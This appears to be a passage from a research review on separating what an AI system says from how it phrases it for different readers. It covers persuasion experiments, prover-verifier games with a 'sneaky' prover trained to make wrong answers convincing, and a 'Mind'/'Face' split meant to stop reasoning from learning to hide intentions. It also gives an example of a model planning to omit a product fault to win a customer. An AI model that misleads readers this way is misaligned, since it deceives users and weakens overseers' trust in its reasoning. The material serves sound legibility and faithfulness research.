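A reward model can also change the content without retraining the model that writes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), models tried to change the political opinions of people in the UK. At each turn in the conversation, one version of the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. With two Llama models, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims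 by 2.22 percentage points.

The chosen replies also contained more claims. Telling the larger Llama to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, so falsehood itself didn't seem to persuade. The errors look more like a by-product of choosing replies that contain a lot of information. A renderer that words a fixed list of claims would have less room to introduce such errors.

### Training a model to be easy to check

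Developers could instead reward answers for being easy to check. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions the prover before accepting or rejecting the claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that machine learning has mainly used such exchanges for training, though one approach, Self-Proving Models, also has a fixed verifier check each answer when the model is in use.

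Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the idea to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

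In the game, a much smaller model acts as the verifier. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convincing to the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.

The next verifier then trains on the new sneaky solutions, so it can learn to spot them. Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people got better at judging its solutions. By the end, people could check its solutions about as well as those the model wrote before this training, which were easy to read but less accurate.

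The game needs both roles and a check on correctness. In another version, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, and continued each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. The early verifiers were easy to exploit, but against some later ones the prover's accuracy stayed at or above 20% for 8,000 training steps. This is the simplest form of the problem with rewarding approval, and researchers can measure it exactly here because every question has a known answer.

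Even with both roles, training the prover to be clear made it less accurate. Kim and Lee put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. This loss is called the "legibility tax". A likely reason is that the same text had to be both the model's working and its explanation. A person solving a hard problem can make rough notes before writing a clean proof, but the prover had to work out the answer in the text meant for the reader.

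### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee divided the prover's job between two models in February 2026. A solver, based on Llama 2 7B, trained only for correct final answers and then stayed fixed. A translator, based on the same model, learned to rewrite its solutions. The game has three players besides the fixed solver:

- The faithful translator receives the problem and the solver's solution, and has to present that solution clearly without changing its answer.
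- The misleading translator also receives the correct answer, and has to argue convincingly for a different one.
- The verifier, based on Qwen2 1.5B, judges whether the final answer in each text is correct.

The verifier's reward depends only on how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Favouring the faithful translator does not increase this reward, because that translator sometimes presents a wrong answer from the solver.

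The faithful translator loses 2 points if it changes the solver's answer. If it keeps the answer, its reward depends on the verifier's score for how convincing the text is, compared with other translations of the same solution. The researchers generate four translations and rescale their scores to average 0.

| Solver's answer | What the faithful translator does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Changes the answer | −2 |
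| Right or wrong | Keeps it, with an average or lower score | −2 |
| Right | Keeps it, with a score v above average | +v |
| Wrong | Keeps it, with a score v above average | −v |

Training still favours convincing translations of wrong answers, even though the last row looks like a penalty for them. Suppose four translations of a wrong solution all keep its answer and have scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Their rewards are −1, −1, −2 and −2, so the two convincing ones do better. With only four translations, the rescaled score can never exceed about 1.7, so an unconvincing translation always does worse. The system therefore relies on the verifier to catch the solver's mistakes, and a reader who sees only the translation could get a wrong answer with a more convincing argument for it.

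Kim and Lee also prove a theorem about an idealised game, where the verifier chooses its strategy first and the translators respond as well as they can. The players are in equilibrium, meaning that none has a reason to change strategy, exactly when three conditions hold:

- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier fully accepts its translation whenever that answer is correct.
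- The verifier fully rejects every text with an incorrect answer.

The earlier game's goal included correctness, but this game can be in equilibrium even when the solver is wrong. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach this equilibrium or that the explanations will be clear. A verifier that ignored the text and solved every problem itself could meet the last two conditions even if the translations were unreadable. The game can therefore teach clarity only if the verifier needs the explanation. This verifier has fewer parameters than the solver but is a newer model, so it may not have been much weaker at school mathematics.

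The accuracy results are on 1,024 test problems:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

Splitting the job removed almost all of the tax, but the lead of nearly 35 points over the single prover overstates the benefit of separate training. The single prover had to start its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low score. Its training also stopped at the fourth round, because the misleading role could no longer catch up with the helpful one, while the translator trained for eight. A fairer comparison would let the single prover reason privately before writing.

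### What agreement on the answer leaves out

The translator's final answers matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, but the prompt included the solver's answer and an instruction to end with it. A model could score 100% by copying that answer, regardless of what it wrote above it.

The problem appears in one of the paper's examples, where a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The trained solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, adds 42 and answers 168. In the last round, the faithful translator lists 42 books for yesterday, calculates 126 for today and then answers 168 without showing the addition. The misleading translator goes through the same two steps and answers 126, which follows the visible working more closely than the correct answer does.

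Kim and Lee describe the faithful version as shorter and more direct, and by their definition it is perfectly faithful. Measuring claim recall would reveal the missing step. Kim and Lee did not test the translations with human readers, so it is unknown whether they were easier to check. The models are small and old. The method also needs a final answer to compare, which a summary of the drug trial does not have.

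A translator can also give reasons that the solver never used. This may not matter for a complete mathematical proof, since a reader can check each step. Kirchner and colleagues note that a legible solution lets someone verify the answer, whether or not it describes how the model found it. But few people can fully check a recommendation to take a drug. If the solver recommended the drug because the user seemed to want it, and the translator cited a lower stroke rate instead, the user would not see the reason to doubt the recommendation.

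Other tests check more than the final answer. In *TRUE* (2026), an independent model receives the steps of an explanation without the problem or the answer, and has to recover the correct answer. The shortened library solution would probably fail because it never mentions adding the two days. This test can catch a missing step, but a complete explanation would pass even if the solver had reasoned differently.

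*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that comes closer to answering that question. An explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. If the solver really adds the two days, it should answer 200 when yesterday's figure is 50. In the drug example, one could remove the user's enthusiasm from the question and see whether the recommendation changes. An observer given an explanation that mentions only the stroke rate would predict no change.

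Training for this kind of faithfulness is harder than training for a fixed answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the right explanation depends on what the particular model does, so developers cannot reuse one set of examples for every model. Its method taught models to disclose what had influenced their decisions, with a correlation of up to 0.664 between influence and disclosure. A translator would also be working from an incomplete record, because visible reasoning does not show everything a model computes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) warns that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that the visible steps affect those answers.

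### Keeping presentation pressure away from the reasoning

Kirchner and colleagues had already suggested the split that Kim and Lee tried. They warned that pressure to make the reasoning look good could reduce accuracy and could also teach a model to hide its intentions. Some safety researchers call the reasoning model the "Mind" and the model that writes for readers the "Face".

Training a model to write pleasing answers can affect its reasoning in at least two ways. If the same model produces both the reasoning and the answer, the training changes the parameters it reasons with. The training may also reward the reasoning directly. El and Zou trained their models on the winning messages and the thoughts that preceded them, although the audience never saw those thoughts. If a model had planned to leave out a product's fault and then won the customer, the training would have reinforced that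 plan along with the message.

With separate models, developers would train only the presenter on the audience's preferences. They would train the solver on correctness, or on another measure that ignores style. People could still inspect the solver's reasoning, which nobody would have trained to look good. This removes one cause of misleading reasoning, though the reasoning may still be incomplete or dishonest.

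Kim and Lee's experiment supports the first half of the argument, because the solver stayed fixed and so could not become less accurate. The experiment didn't test whether the reasoning was more honest than that of a single model trained for both jobs. Xu and colleagues' neutral-article experiment, which used separate models for content and style, is closer to ordinary writing. But neither experiment trained a presenter on human approval, which one would expect to cause the most distortion.

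Even a separate presenter could learn to turn an accurate draft into the cheerful version of the drug trial if it were rewarded only for approval. A flat penalty like the one Kim and Lee use for a changed answer could help prevent this. The presenter would earn a score for style only if its text kept every required claim and added nothing unsupported. Any other text would get the same low score, so a cheerful tone would not make up for leaving out the kidney exclusion.

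A presenter trained against the claim checker could learn wordings that make the checker mark a missing claim as present. Developers could retrain the checker on texts with those wordings between rounds, as they do with the verifier. They would also need people to compare some of the texts with the solver's output, because if the presenter and checker train only against each other, both could stop matching how readers understand the text.

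## Do readers at different levels get the same facts?

A presenter that writes well for one reader can still give another reader different facts. The doctor's version of the drug trial might include the kidney exclusion while the patient's version omits it, even if neither contains a false statement. Most experiments described so far had only one kind of reader, so they could not reveal such differences. Research on simplification, medical writing and science summaries better indicates how often they occur.

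### Three ways to get a simpler sentence wrong

*Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) sorts errors into three kinds. Insertion adds information, which lowers claim precision. Deletion removes information, which lowers claim recall. Substitution changes information, which lowers both because an unsupported claim replaces the correct one.

The researchers studied simplified sentences from Simple English Wikipedia and from Newsela, a collection of news stories that professional editors rewrote at four reading levels. Three crowdworkers compared each simplified sentence with its original and rated how serious each kind of error was. The table gives the percentage of sentences at Newsela's simplest level where an error changed the main idea, for the editors (400 sentences) and for three older neural systems.

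| Error | Editors | Dress | EditNTS | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 42.9% | 32.1% | 44.2% | 26.9% |
| Insertion | 11.1% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Substitution | 0.8% | 15.9% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

Deletion was the most common serious error in every column, including the editors'. The editors' figure probably overstates the loss, because they rewrote whole articles and could have moved a fact into the next sentence. Much of the loss seems to come from shortening. The editors' sentences without a deletion were about as long as the originals, while those that lost the main idea were half as long on average. Substitutions look more like a fault of the systems, since the editors' texts they learned from contained few.

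The categories can overlap. In a medical example, the original reported no difference in complication rates, and the simplified version said there was not enough evidence to tell. Devaraj and colleagues class this as an insertion, but it also replaces the original finding.

### Five versions of the same news story

The closest test of consistency across audiences comes from journalism. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) had four models adapt 12 news articles from Germany, Australia and China for five audiences: young people who get their news from social media, radio listeners over 65, people reading in a second language, residents of a small town, and specialists. One prompt only asked for an adaptation. The other also told the model to keep the facts, who said what, how certain each statement was, and the balance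 between positions. This produced 480 versions, with a target of 120 to 180 words for those in German and English.

A researcher and a journalist chose 31 facts that were essential to understanding the stories, two to four per article. An entailment model was then used to check which of these facts each version kept. Its output matched human judgments in 91.3% of 103 cases, although the researchers had used the same cases to choose its threshold.

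| Model | Facts kept, simple prompt | Facts kept, told to preserve meaning | Average distance between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 77.8% | 82.8% | 0.21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.2% | 82.1% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.6% | 79.9% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 0.29 |

The versions left out about a quarter of the essential facts, and the longer instruction helped them keep only 3 to 9 percentage points more. The length limit may explain some of the loss, but 150 words are more than enough for four facts. Devaraj and colleagues' scale is a looser test and did not detect the loss. A model judge using it on the same versions found no omission that changed a story's main idea, and people agreed with the judge on all 40 versions they checked.

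The last column gives the distance between versions for different audiences. This is the number of facts kept in only one of two versions, divided by the number kept in at least one. For example, in a German story about turning vacant buildings into affordable housing, DeepSeek's version for second-language readers included the fact that safety requirements would remain in force, but its version for young readers left this out.

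Much of the loss was common to all audiences. GPT-6 Luna kept 77.6% of the essential facts overall. If it had dropped facts at random, independently in each version, the average distance between versions would have been about 0.37. The actual average was 0.24, which means the versions tended to lose the same facts. The gap in expertise between readers had no consistent effect. Luna's versions differed most between older listeners and second-language readers, while Qwen's differed most between young people and small-town residents.

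Yu and colleagues did not generate two versions for the same audience with the same prompt, so their results can't separate the effect of the audience from variation between runs.

### Medical text for patients and children

A version can keep a claim but change how certain it sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured this with 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen for containing a marker of uncertainty such as "suggests". Five models paraphrased each sentence and also simplified it for a patient. One report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for an unusual finding, but the paraphrase presented it as the cause. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were more certain than the original and the percentage that were less certain.

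| Model | Paraphrase | Version for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.3% | 26.8% |

Four of the five models changed the certainty more often when they only paraphrased than when they wrote for a patient, so writing for a patient was not the main cause. Across the two tasks, four models raised certainty at least 1.5 times as often as they lowered it, while Llama did the opposite. Rewriting research findings as newspaper reports changed the certainty far more often, in 44–75% of outputs.

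GPT-5.4 mini made these judgements. Belem and colleagues compared it with 129 people on 240 pairs of texts, and it agreed with the average opinion more closely than a typical person did. But people agreed only weakly with each other, and the comparison did not include versions for patients. In whole radiology reports, the rate was only 2–5% of sentences, measured with a method the researchers have not fully validated.

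Committing to the content first wouldn't prevent these changes, and repeated rewriting can make them worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive paraphrases. Writing the patient's version directly from the committed content is therefore probably safer than simplifying the doctor's version.

Versions for young children leave out more facts, and reviewers may not object. *MedReadCtrl* (2025) trains a model to write medical text at a chosen school grade. One input defined an X-ray of the spinal cord taken after an injection of contrast medium. For second grade, at about age seven, the model wrote "A special picture of the spine that helps doctors see inside." This omits the X-ray and the injection, but the reviewer gave it 5 out of 5 for accuracy and consistency. GPT-4's version mentioned the X-ray and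 a "special dye" and got the same two scores, but only 3 for clarity.

The shorter version contains nothing false and may be all a curious child needs, but a child about to have the procedure would probably want to know about the injection. This is only one example, but it suggests that a text can get a high accuracy rating even if it leaves out facts some readers would want.

### Broader claims in science summaries

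Summaries of research often lose the limits of a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of three things:

- described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, as in "the drug helps older adults";
- reported a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people studied;
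- recommended an action.

A generalised conclusion can be correct, so the study compared each summary with its source text. For 100 medical abstracts, it used two prompts, a simple request for a summary and one that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Generalised conclusions, simple request | Generalised conclusions, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
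| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion overall, and increased them for every model that received both requests except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they didn't test this.

Some of the changes are minor, such as "did not" becoming "does not" in a finding about coffee. Others could affect treatment. One abstract reported that two doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. Llama's summary called the drug effective and safe for young people with diabetes and left out the doses and the 26-week period.

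For 100 full medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by human experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*. Those experts write for other experts, however, so this comparison doesn't show how well people write for patients.

More specific instructions may work better than a general demand for accuracy. The longer prompt in the news study listed what the model had to preserve, and it helped all four models. Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve meaning and certainty and to avoid unsupported content, which together cut changes in certainty from 64.3% to 41.9% in the newspaper task. The studies used different models and measures, so the wording of the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

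The studies' results also differ on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Setting it to zero reduced the odds of generalised conclusions by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests but made changes in certainty more common in Belem and colleagues' tests, so there is no good reason yet to rely on it.

Models may also accept broad claims more readily than people do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated scientific conclusions more favourably than both laypeople and experts did. Readers in the same study found claims about whole categories more generalisable than claims in the past tense, but less credible. A writer therefore does not need to leave out a study's limits to make the text more convincing.

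The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested are old by late 2026, but newer ones also overstate what papers establish. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether models could tell if anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers that appeared after the models' training and that the models could not retrieve. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said so plainly, according to two AI judges. Most of its other answers acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having nearly answered it.

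The models could recognise most of these overstatements. Of 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering the question, 34 were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those when they checked the papers separately. Zyskind tested judgements about novelty, not summaries for patients, but the error again seems to arise when a model turns the information it has into an ordinary answer.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that a model often interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. The study covered one model and a small set of journals. If the pattern holds for other models and journals, committed content taken from an abstract would make the doctor's and the patient's versions equally overconfident.

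### When a correct explanation counts as an error

Simpler texts often need extra information. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026) uses the example of a technical abstract which reports that losing a gene in zebrafish embryos causes "excessive Schwann cell proliferation and disrupts myelination". A lay reader needs to be told what Schwann cells and myelin are, but a specialist usually knows already.

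A strict precision score counts these explanations as unsupported. In the plain-language medical summaries that You and Guo studied, about 29% of the 2,740 labelled sentences were explanations that could not be confirmed from the abstract. Even if every summary were accurate, the set would therefore score at most about 71%. The exact percentage is uncertain because annotators agreed only moderately about which sentences were explanations.

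Examples cause the same difficulty. Yu and colleagues interviewed a journalist who had reported on research into music and recovery from surgery, using Taylor Swift as the example for younger listeners and Metallica for older ones. A strict checker would mark both names as unsupported unless the research mentioned them, even though neither example has to change the finding.

Evaluators treat additions differently. Devaraj and colleagues grade an insertion by whether it changes the main idea, and note that explaining jargon can be useful. Yu and colleagues measure how many essential facts survive, so an added definition does not lower the score. The checker by You and Guo is the only one of these methods that can confirm whether a definition is true, because it also consults medical reference works.

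However, ignoring all additions would be unsafe. *Sci2Pol* (2025), which tested models on writing policy briefs from scientific papers, found that they sometimes added stock explanations that the paper did not support. In a patient's version of the drug trial, "A stroke happens when a blood vessel in the brain is blocked or bursts" is useful background. "Doctors can usually stop the bleeding quickly" looks similar, but the trial does not support it and it makes the drug seem safer.

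A commit-then-render system could avoid much of this problem by adding the definitions, each with its own source, to the committed content. A person could approve them once, and the renderer would then not need to generate its own. The checker could treat everything else as unsupported.

### Did INSIGHT measure its own rule?

*INSIGHT* (Bagaria, 2025) describes a system that detects AI-generated images and explains its verdicts to different audiences. One model explains what looks artificial, such as a reflection at an impossible angle. A second scores how clear, specific and relevant the explanation is, and a third checks it against the image. After these checks, a paraphraser writes technical, general and simplified versions. According to the paper, "the visual claim must remain identical" in every version.

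Bagaria evaluated the three versions as follows:

| Version | School grade needed to read it | Preference score | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | 14.1 | 62% | 0.98 |
| General summary | 8.3 | 88% | 0.95 |
| Simplified summary | 6.1 | 85% | 0.92 |

The reading grades show that the style changed. The only evidence that the claims stayed the same is BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words and is a poor test of whether facts are preserved. In Devaraj and colleagues' data, its correlation with error severity was −0.75 for deletions but only −0.13 for substitutions. A version that moved the faulty reflection from the left window to the right could still get a high score. The preference scores don't help either, because they came from a small language model imitating readers.

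Another gap is that the check against the image comes before the paraphrasing, so the final report can show a paraphrase next to a confidence score for the original explanation. The check also has a false-support rate of 7–12%, and any mistake it misses can reach all three audiences. Bagaria could test the rule by rerunning the check on each paraphrase and comparing the paraphrase's claims with those in the verified explanation.

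### Has anyone compared the two designs?

A non-exhaustive search found no experiment that compared writing directly for several reading levels with writing each version from one fixed set of claims. The closest studies each include part of that comparison.

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, gave models an expert-written report for each of 98 scientific questions and had them write five answers from it, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. The researchers expected each level to contain more facts than the one below. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was best at adjusting jargon, did this across all five levels for only 33% of the questions. The pattern was similar when the levels ran from a child to an expert. But the study counted facts without checking whether the answers contained the same ones, so two answers with ten facts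 each could have had none in common.

Zyskind's correction is the best evidence for fixed content. A template stated the model's yes-or-no judgement first, then used the model's separate checks to explain what the closest paper had left unanswered. When six systems received the same papers, the share of answers that plainly called an open question open rose from 52% to 92%. Asking the models to begin with their judgement raised it only to 63%, because their later descriptions of earlier work made the message unclear again. The template was built to state this conclusion, so a high score is unsurprising, and it had only one audience. AI readers' interpretations of the corrected answers were also mixed.

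| Study | Audiences | Fixed content | What it checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Five | No, only a shared article | Which essential facts each version kept |
| Panigrahi and August | Five | No, only a shared report | How many facts each version contained |
| Bagaria | Three | Yes, a checked explanation | Similarity of wording |
| Zyskind | One | Yes, the model's own judgements | Whether the answer stated one conclusion plainly |

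These studies support two limited conclusions. Models that adapt a shared source directly often give different readers different essential facts, and a template can keep a conclusion that a model's own wording obscures. The studies don't show whether a language model would preserve a fixed list of claims better at several reading levels. The design that removed users' identities from their questions came close to showing this, but its main test covered only the neutral answers, before any restyling.

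Readers at different levels may not want the same facts. Before their main test, Panigrahi and August let 16 people, mostly from science and engineering, adjust the complexity of a chatbot's answers. Thirteen wanted the simpler versions to have less information as well as less jargon. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) generates explanations for readers such as patients and data scientists, and found that adapting the explanations to the reader changed both content and style.

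*X+Slides* (2026) weights information by its usefulness to each audience. The best system it tested scored 0.714 out of 1 for coverage, and scores were lower for specialists than for learners. Expert versions can therefore lose important content too.

The comparison outlined earlier between a direct arm and a commit-then-render arm could use Yu and colleagues' 12 articles and five audiences. The 31 essential facts would be the list of required claims, hidden from both arms.

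## What can still mislead when every fact has been kept?

An adapted news article could keep every essential fact and still leave readers with a false belief. Claim checkers compare what two texts state, but readers also draw conclusions from what the writer leaves out and which accurate wording the writer chooses.

### Suggesting without stating

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, called such conclusions implicatures. Listeners normally expect a speaker to cooperate by giving enough information for the purpose, making claims the speaker believes and has evidence for, staying relevant, and using clear, orderly wording. When a remark seems to fall short, they look for an explanation that would make it cooperative and treat that explanation as part of the message.

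In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job. The reference mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. Both claims may be true, but the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy, because a teacher with anything better to say would have said it. Grice points out that an implicature like this can be false even if the statement behind it is true, so an output can score perfectly on claim precision and still mislead.

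Vague wording can have a similar effect. If someone is asked for a friend's address and answers "Somewhere in the South of France", they suggest that they don't know the town. If the patient's version of the drug trial results reads "some people had serious bleeding", the patient may conclude that nobody counted the cases.

Some implicatures, which are things a speaker suggests without stating, survive rewording because they depend only on what is said and on the situation. A job reference that praises only the candidate's punctuality is damaging however it is worded. Other implicatures depend on the phrasing. A reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" suggests that the performance was terrible, which "sang" would not. In a commit-then-render design, one step chooses the claims and a later step, the renderer, puts them into words.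 If the choice of claims creates a false suggestion, the first step has to correct it, because the correction requires another claim and the renderer isn't allowed to add one. If the phrasing creates the false suggestion, it may not exist until the renderer writes the sentence.

Whether an answer misleads also depends on the question. Drivers who have run out of petrol and are told there is a garage round the corner will assume it's open. Likewise, if a patient with kidney disease asks whether the drug is safe and the answer opens with the trial's results, she will probably assume they apply to her until she reads that the trial excluded people with kidney disease. Without her question as input, a renderer has no basis for putting the exclusion first.

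### Two true sentences and a false link

"John went to the shop" and "John bought an apple" are separate claims. "John went to the shop and bought an apple" suggests that he bought it there, which may be wrong.

A summary of the drug trial can mislead in the same way if it says "Serious bleeding doubled, and the trial ended after one year." Both halves are correct, but many readers would conclude that the researchers stopped the trial because of the bleeding. None of the five claims gives a reason for the trial ending. A checker that splits the sentence into atomic claims would mark both halves as supported.

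Removing "and" may not help, because two neighbouring sentences can suggest the same link. Grice notes that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause. "The trial ended after one year, as planned" would cancel the suggested link, but the committed content doesn't include that fact. Adding "The report does not explain why" would be accurate, but it could make an unimportant detail look suspicious. Grice also notes that unnecessary information can mislead people who assume there must be a reason for it.

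### One trial on two scales

Numbers can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. In the drug trial, the absolute change is the difference between the yearly rates with and without the drug, and the relative change divides that difference by the rate without it:

Strokes: 4% − 3% = 1 percentage point, and 1/4 = 25% fewer

Bleeding: 2% − 1% = 1 percentage point, and 1/1 = 100% more

A writer can therefore describe the trial in four ways.

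| Benefit | Harm | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter fewer strokes | Serious bleeding doubled | The harm is much larger |
| One fewer stroke per 100 people a year | One more serious bleed per 100 people a year | They affect equal numbers |
| A quarter fewer strokes | One more serious bleed per 100 people a year | The drug is clearly worth taking |
| One fewer stroke per 100 people a year | Serious bleeding doubled | The drug is clearly not worth taking |

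The treated group had 10,000 people, so at these rates the drug prevented about 100 strokes and caused about 100 serious bleeds. The second row reflects this best, but it doesn't settle whether to take the drug, because a patient may fear a stroke more than a bleed. Using relative figures for both is consistent but still misleading, because strokes were more common than bleeds to begin with.

Straight Statistics' *Mismatched Framing* gives that name to the third row's combination of a relative benefit and an absolute harm, and describes it as endemic in medicine. *Improving depiction of benefits and harms* reviewed studies in leading medical journals and found that one in three of those reporting both benefits and harms didn't use the same measure for both. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (2023) gives the example of a US panel that advises on screening, which reported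 that one bowel examination reduced the risk of death by 59% but perforated the bowel in about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 cases.

If a system copied these figures into its committed content, that content would mix two scales, and a faithful renderer would keep both. The content step should therefore convert both figures to the same scale. It can't do this if the source omits the underlying rates, because a 59% reduction could mean many lives saved or very few.

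### How much the frame matters

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the classic experiment, in which students imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group of 152, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain rather than take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read the same options described by deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

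Implicature may explain part of the difference. Some students could have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions weren't quite equivalent to them.

*Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (I.M. Matters, 2011) describes a Geneva survey on the framing of medical results. Researchers sent doctors and recently hospitalised patients the results of an imaginary trial that compared a new drug with an old one. Each person received one of four descriptions of the results. The table gives the percentage who rated the new drug as more effective.

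| Description | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 96% survived with the new drug and 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| 4% died with the new drug and 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| The new drug reduced deaths by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

The first two descriptions contain the same information, so the gap of 15 to 17 points between them comes from framing alone. The third omits the death rates, so its reduction of a third could mean a fall from 6% to 4% or from 0.06% to 0.04%. A required-claims list that included both death rates would reveal this omission, but the first two descriptions would both pass.

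Doctors and patients didn't differ significantly on any of the descriptions, so the doctor's version should be checked for framing as well as the patient's. The response rates were 56% for doctors and 65% for patients.

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011), a review of 35 studies, also found no difference between health professionals and the public. On average, people saw a risk reduction as larger when it was stated in relative rather than absolute terms, by 0.41 standard deviations, and found it more persuasive, by 0.66. They understood both formats about equally well. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013) concludes that relative figures reduce understanding. The two may not conflict, because Cochrane's estimate for understanding is uncertain enough to allow a moderate effect in either direction.

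None of the comparisons in the Cochrane review measured what people did. *Communicating Absolute Fracture Risk Reduction and the Acceptance of Treatment for Osteoporosis* (2022) comes a little closer. In that study, 23.7% of participants said they would accept a treatment for weak bones when they knew only its relative benefit, then declined it after seeing the absolute benefit. Everyone saw the relative figure first, so a few may simply have changed their minds on reflection.

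### What does "likely" mean?

Words for confidence are less precise than numbers, and readers interpret them differently. In 1951, a group of US intelligence officials approved a report that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

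Defining a phrase may not be enough to prevent readers from misinterpreting it. The UN's climate panel assigns a range of probabilities to phrases such as "very likely". Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how people interpreted sentences from the panel's reports, and found that their interpretations differed significantly from the official ranges, even when they could look up those ranges.

Content includes the degree of confidence, so changing "likely" to "will" is a content error, even if every number stays the same. Swapping "likely" for "probably" is harder to judge. For each uncertain claim, the committed content could store a probability range and the words the renderer may use for it, and the final text could print the range next to the word. Many claims have no such range, so the committed content could instead give their basis, such as "one trial, lasting one year".

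Uneven hedging can also bias a comparison, as mixed scales can. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* reports that statements about harms are more likely to be hedged than statements about benefits. "The drug reduces strokes but may increase serious bleeding" sounds balanced, but it hedges only the harm, even though both findings come from the same trial. They should be hedged equally unless the trial measured one less reliably.

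Stressing that a claim is certain can make it seem less certain. Grice describes someone who, when asked whether something is true, volunteers that it is certain and lists the evidence. The listener may then suspect that it's controversial.

### Hovy's case against the one-way pipeline

In *Two Types of Planning in Language Generation* (1988), Eduard Hovy argued that a speaker's aims towards the listener affect both what to say and how to say it. As evidence, he used his program PAULINE, which could write more than 100 accounts of one event at Yale University in April 1986. Students had built a shantytown on campus to press Yale to withdraw its money from companies doing business in South Africa. Officials tore it down, police arrested 76 students, and Yale eventually let the students rebuild it.

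PAULINE's user chose which side the program's text favored and the program's relationship with the listener. A formal version favoring the protesters described "a large number of concerned students" and added that the local community supported them. An informal version favoring Yale described "a few shiftless students" and added that Yale had asked them to build elsewhere. PAULINE drew both versions from the same network of about 120 facts and concepts.

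Some of the slant came from how the program joined topics. It used patterns such as "not only X, but Y" so that a neutral Y took on the slant given to X. It could also add interpretations that were not in the original network. In another version that Hovy (1987) describes, the students "took over" the plaza and Yale was "being conciliatory".

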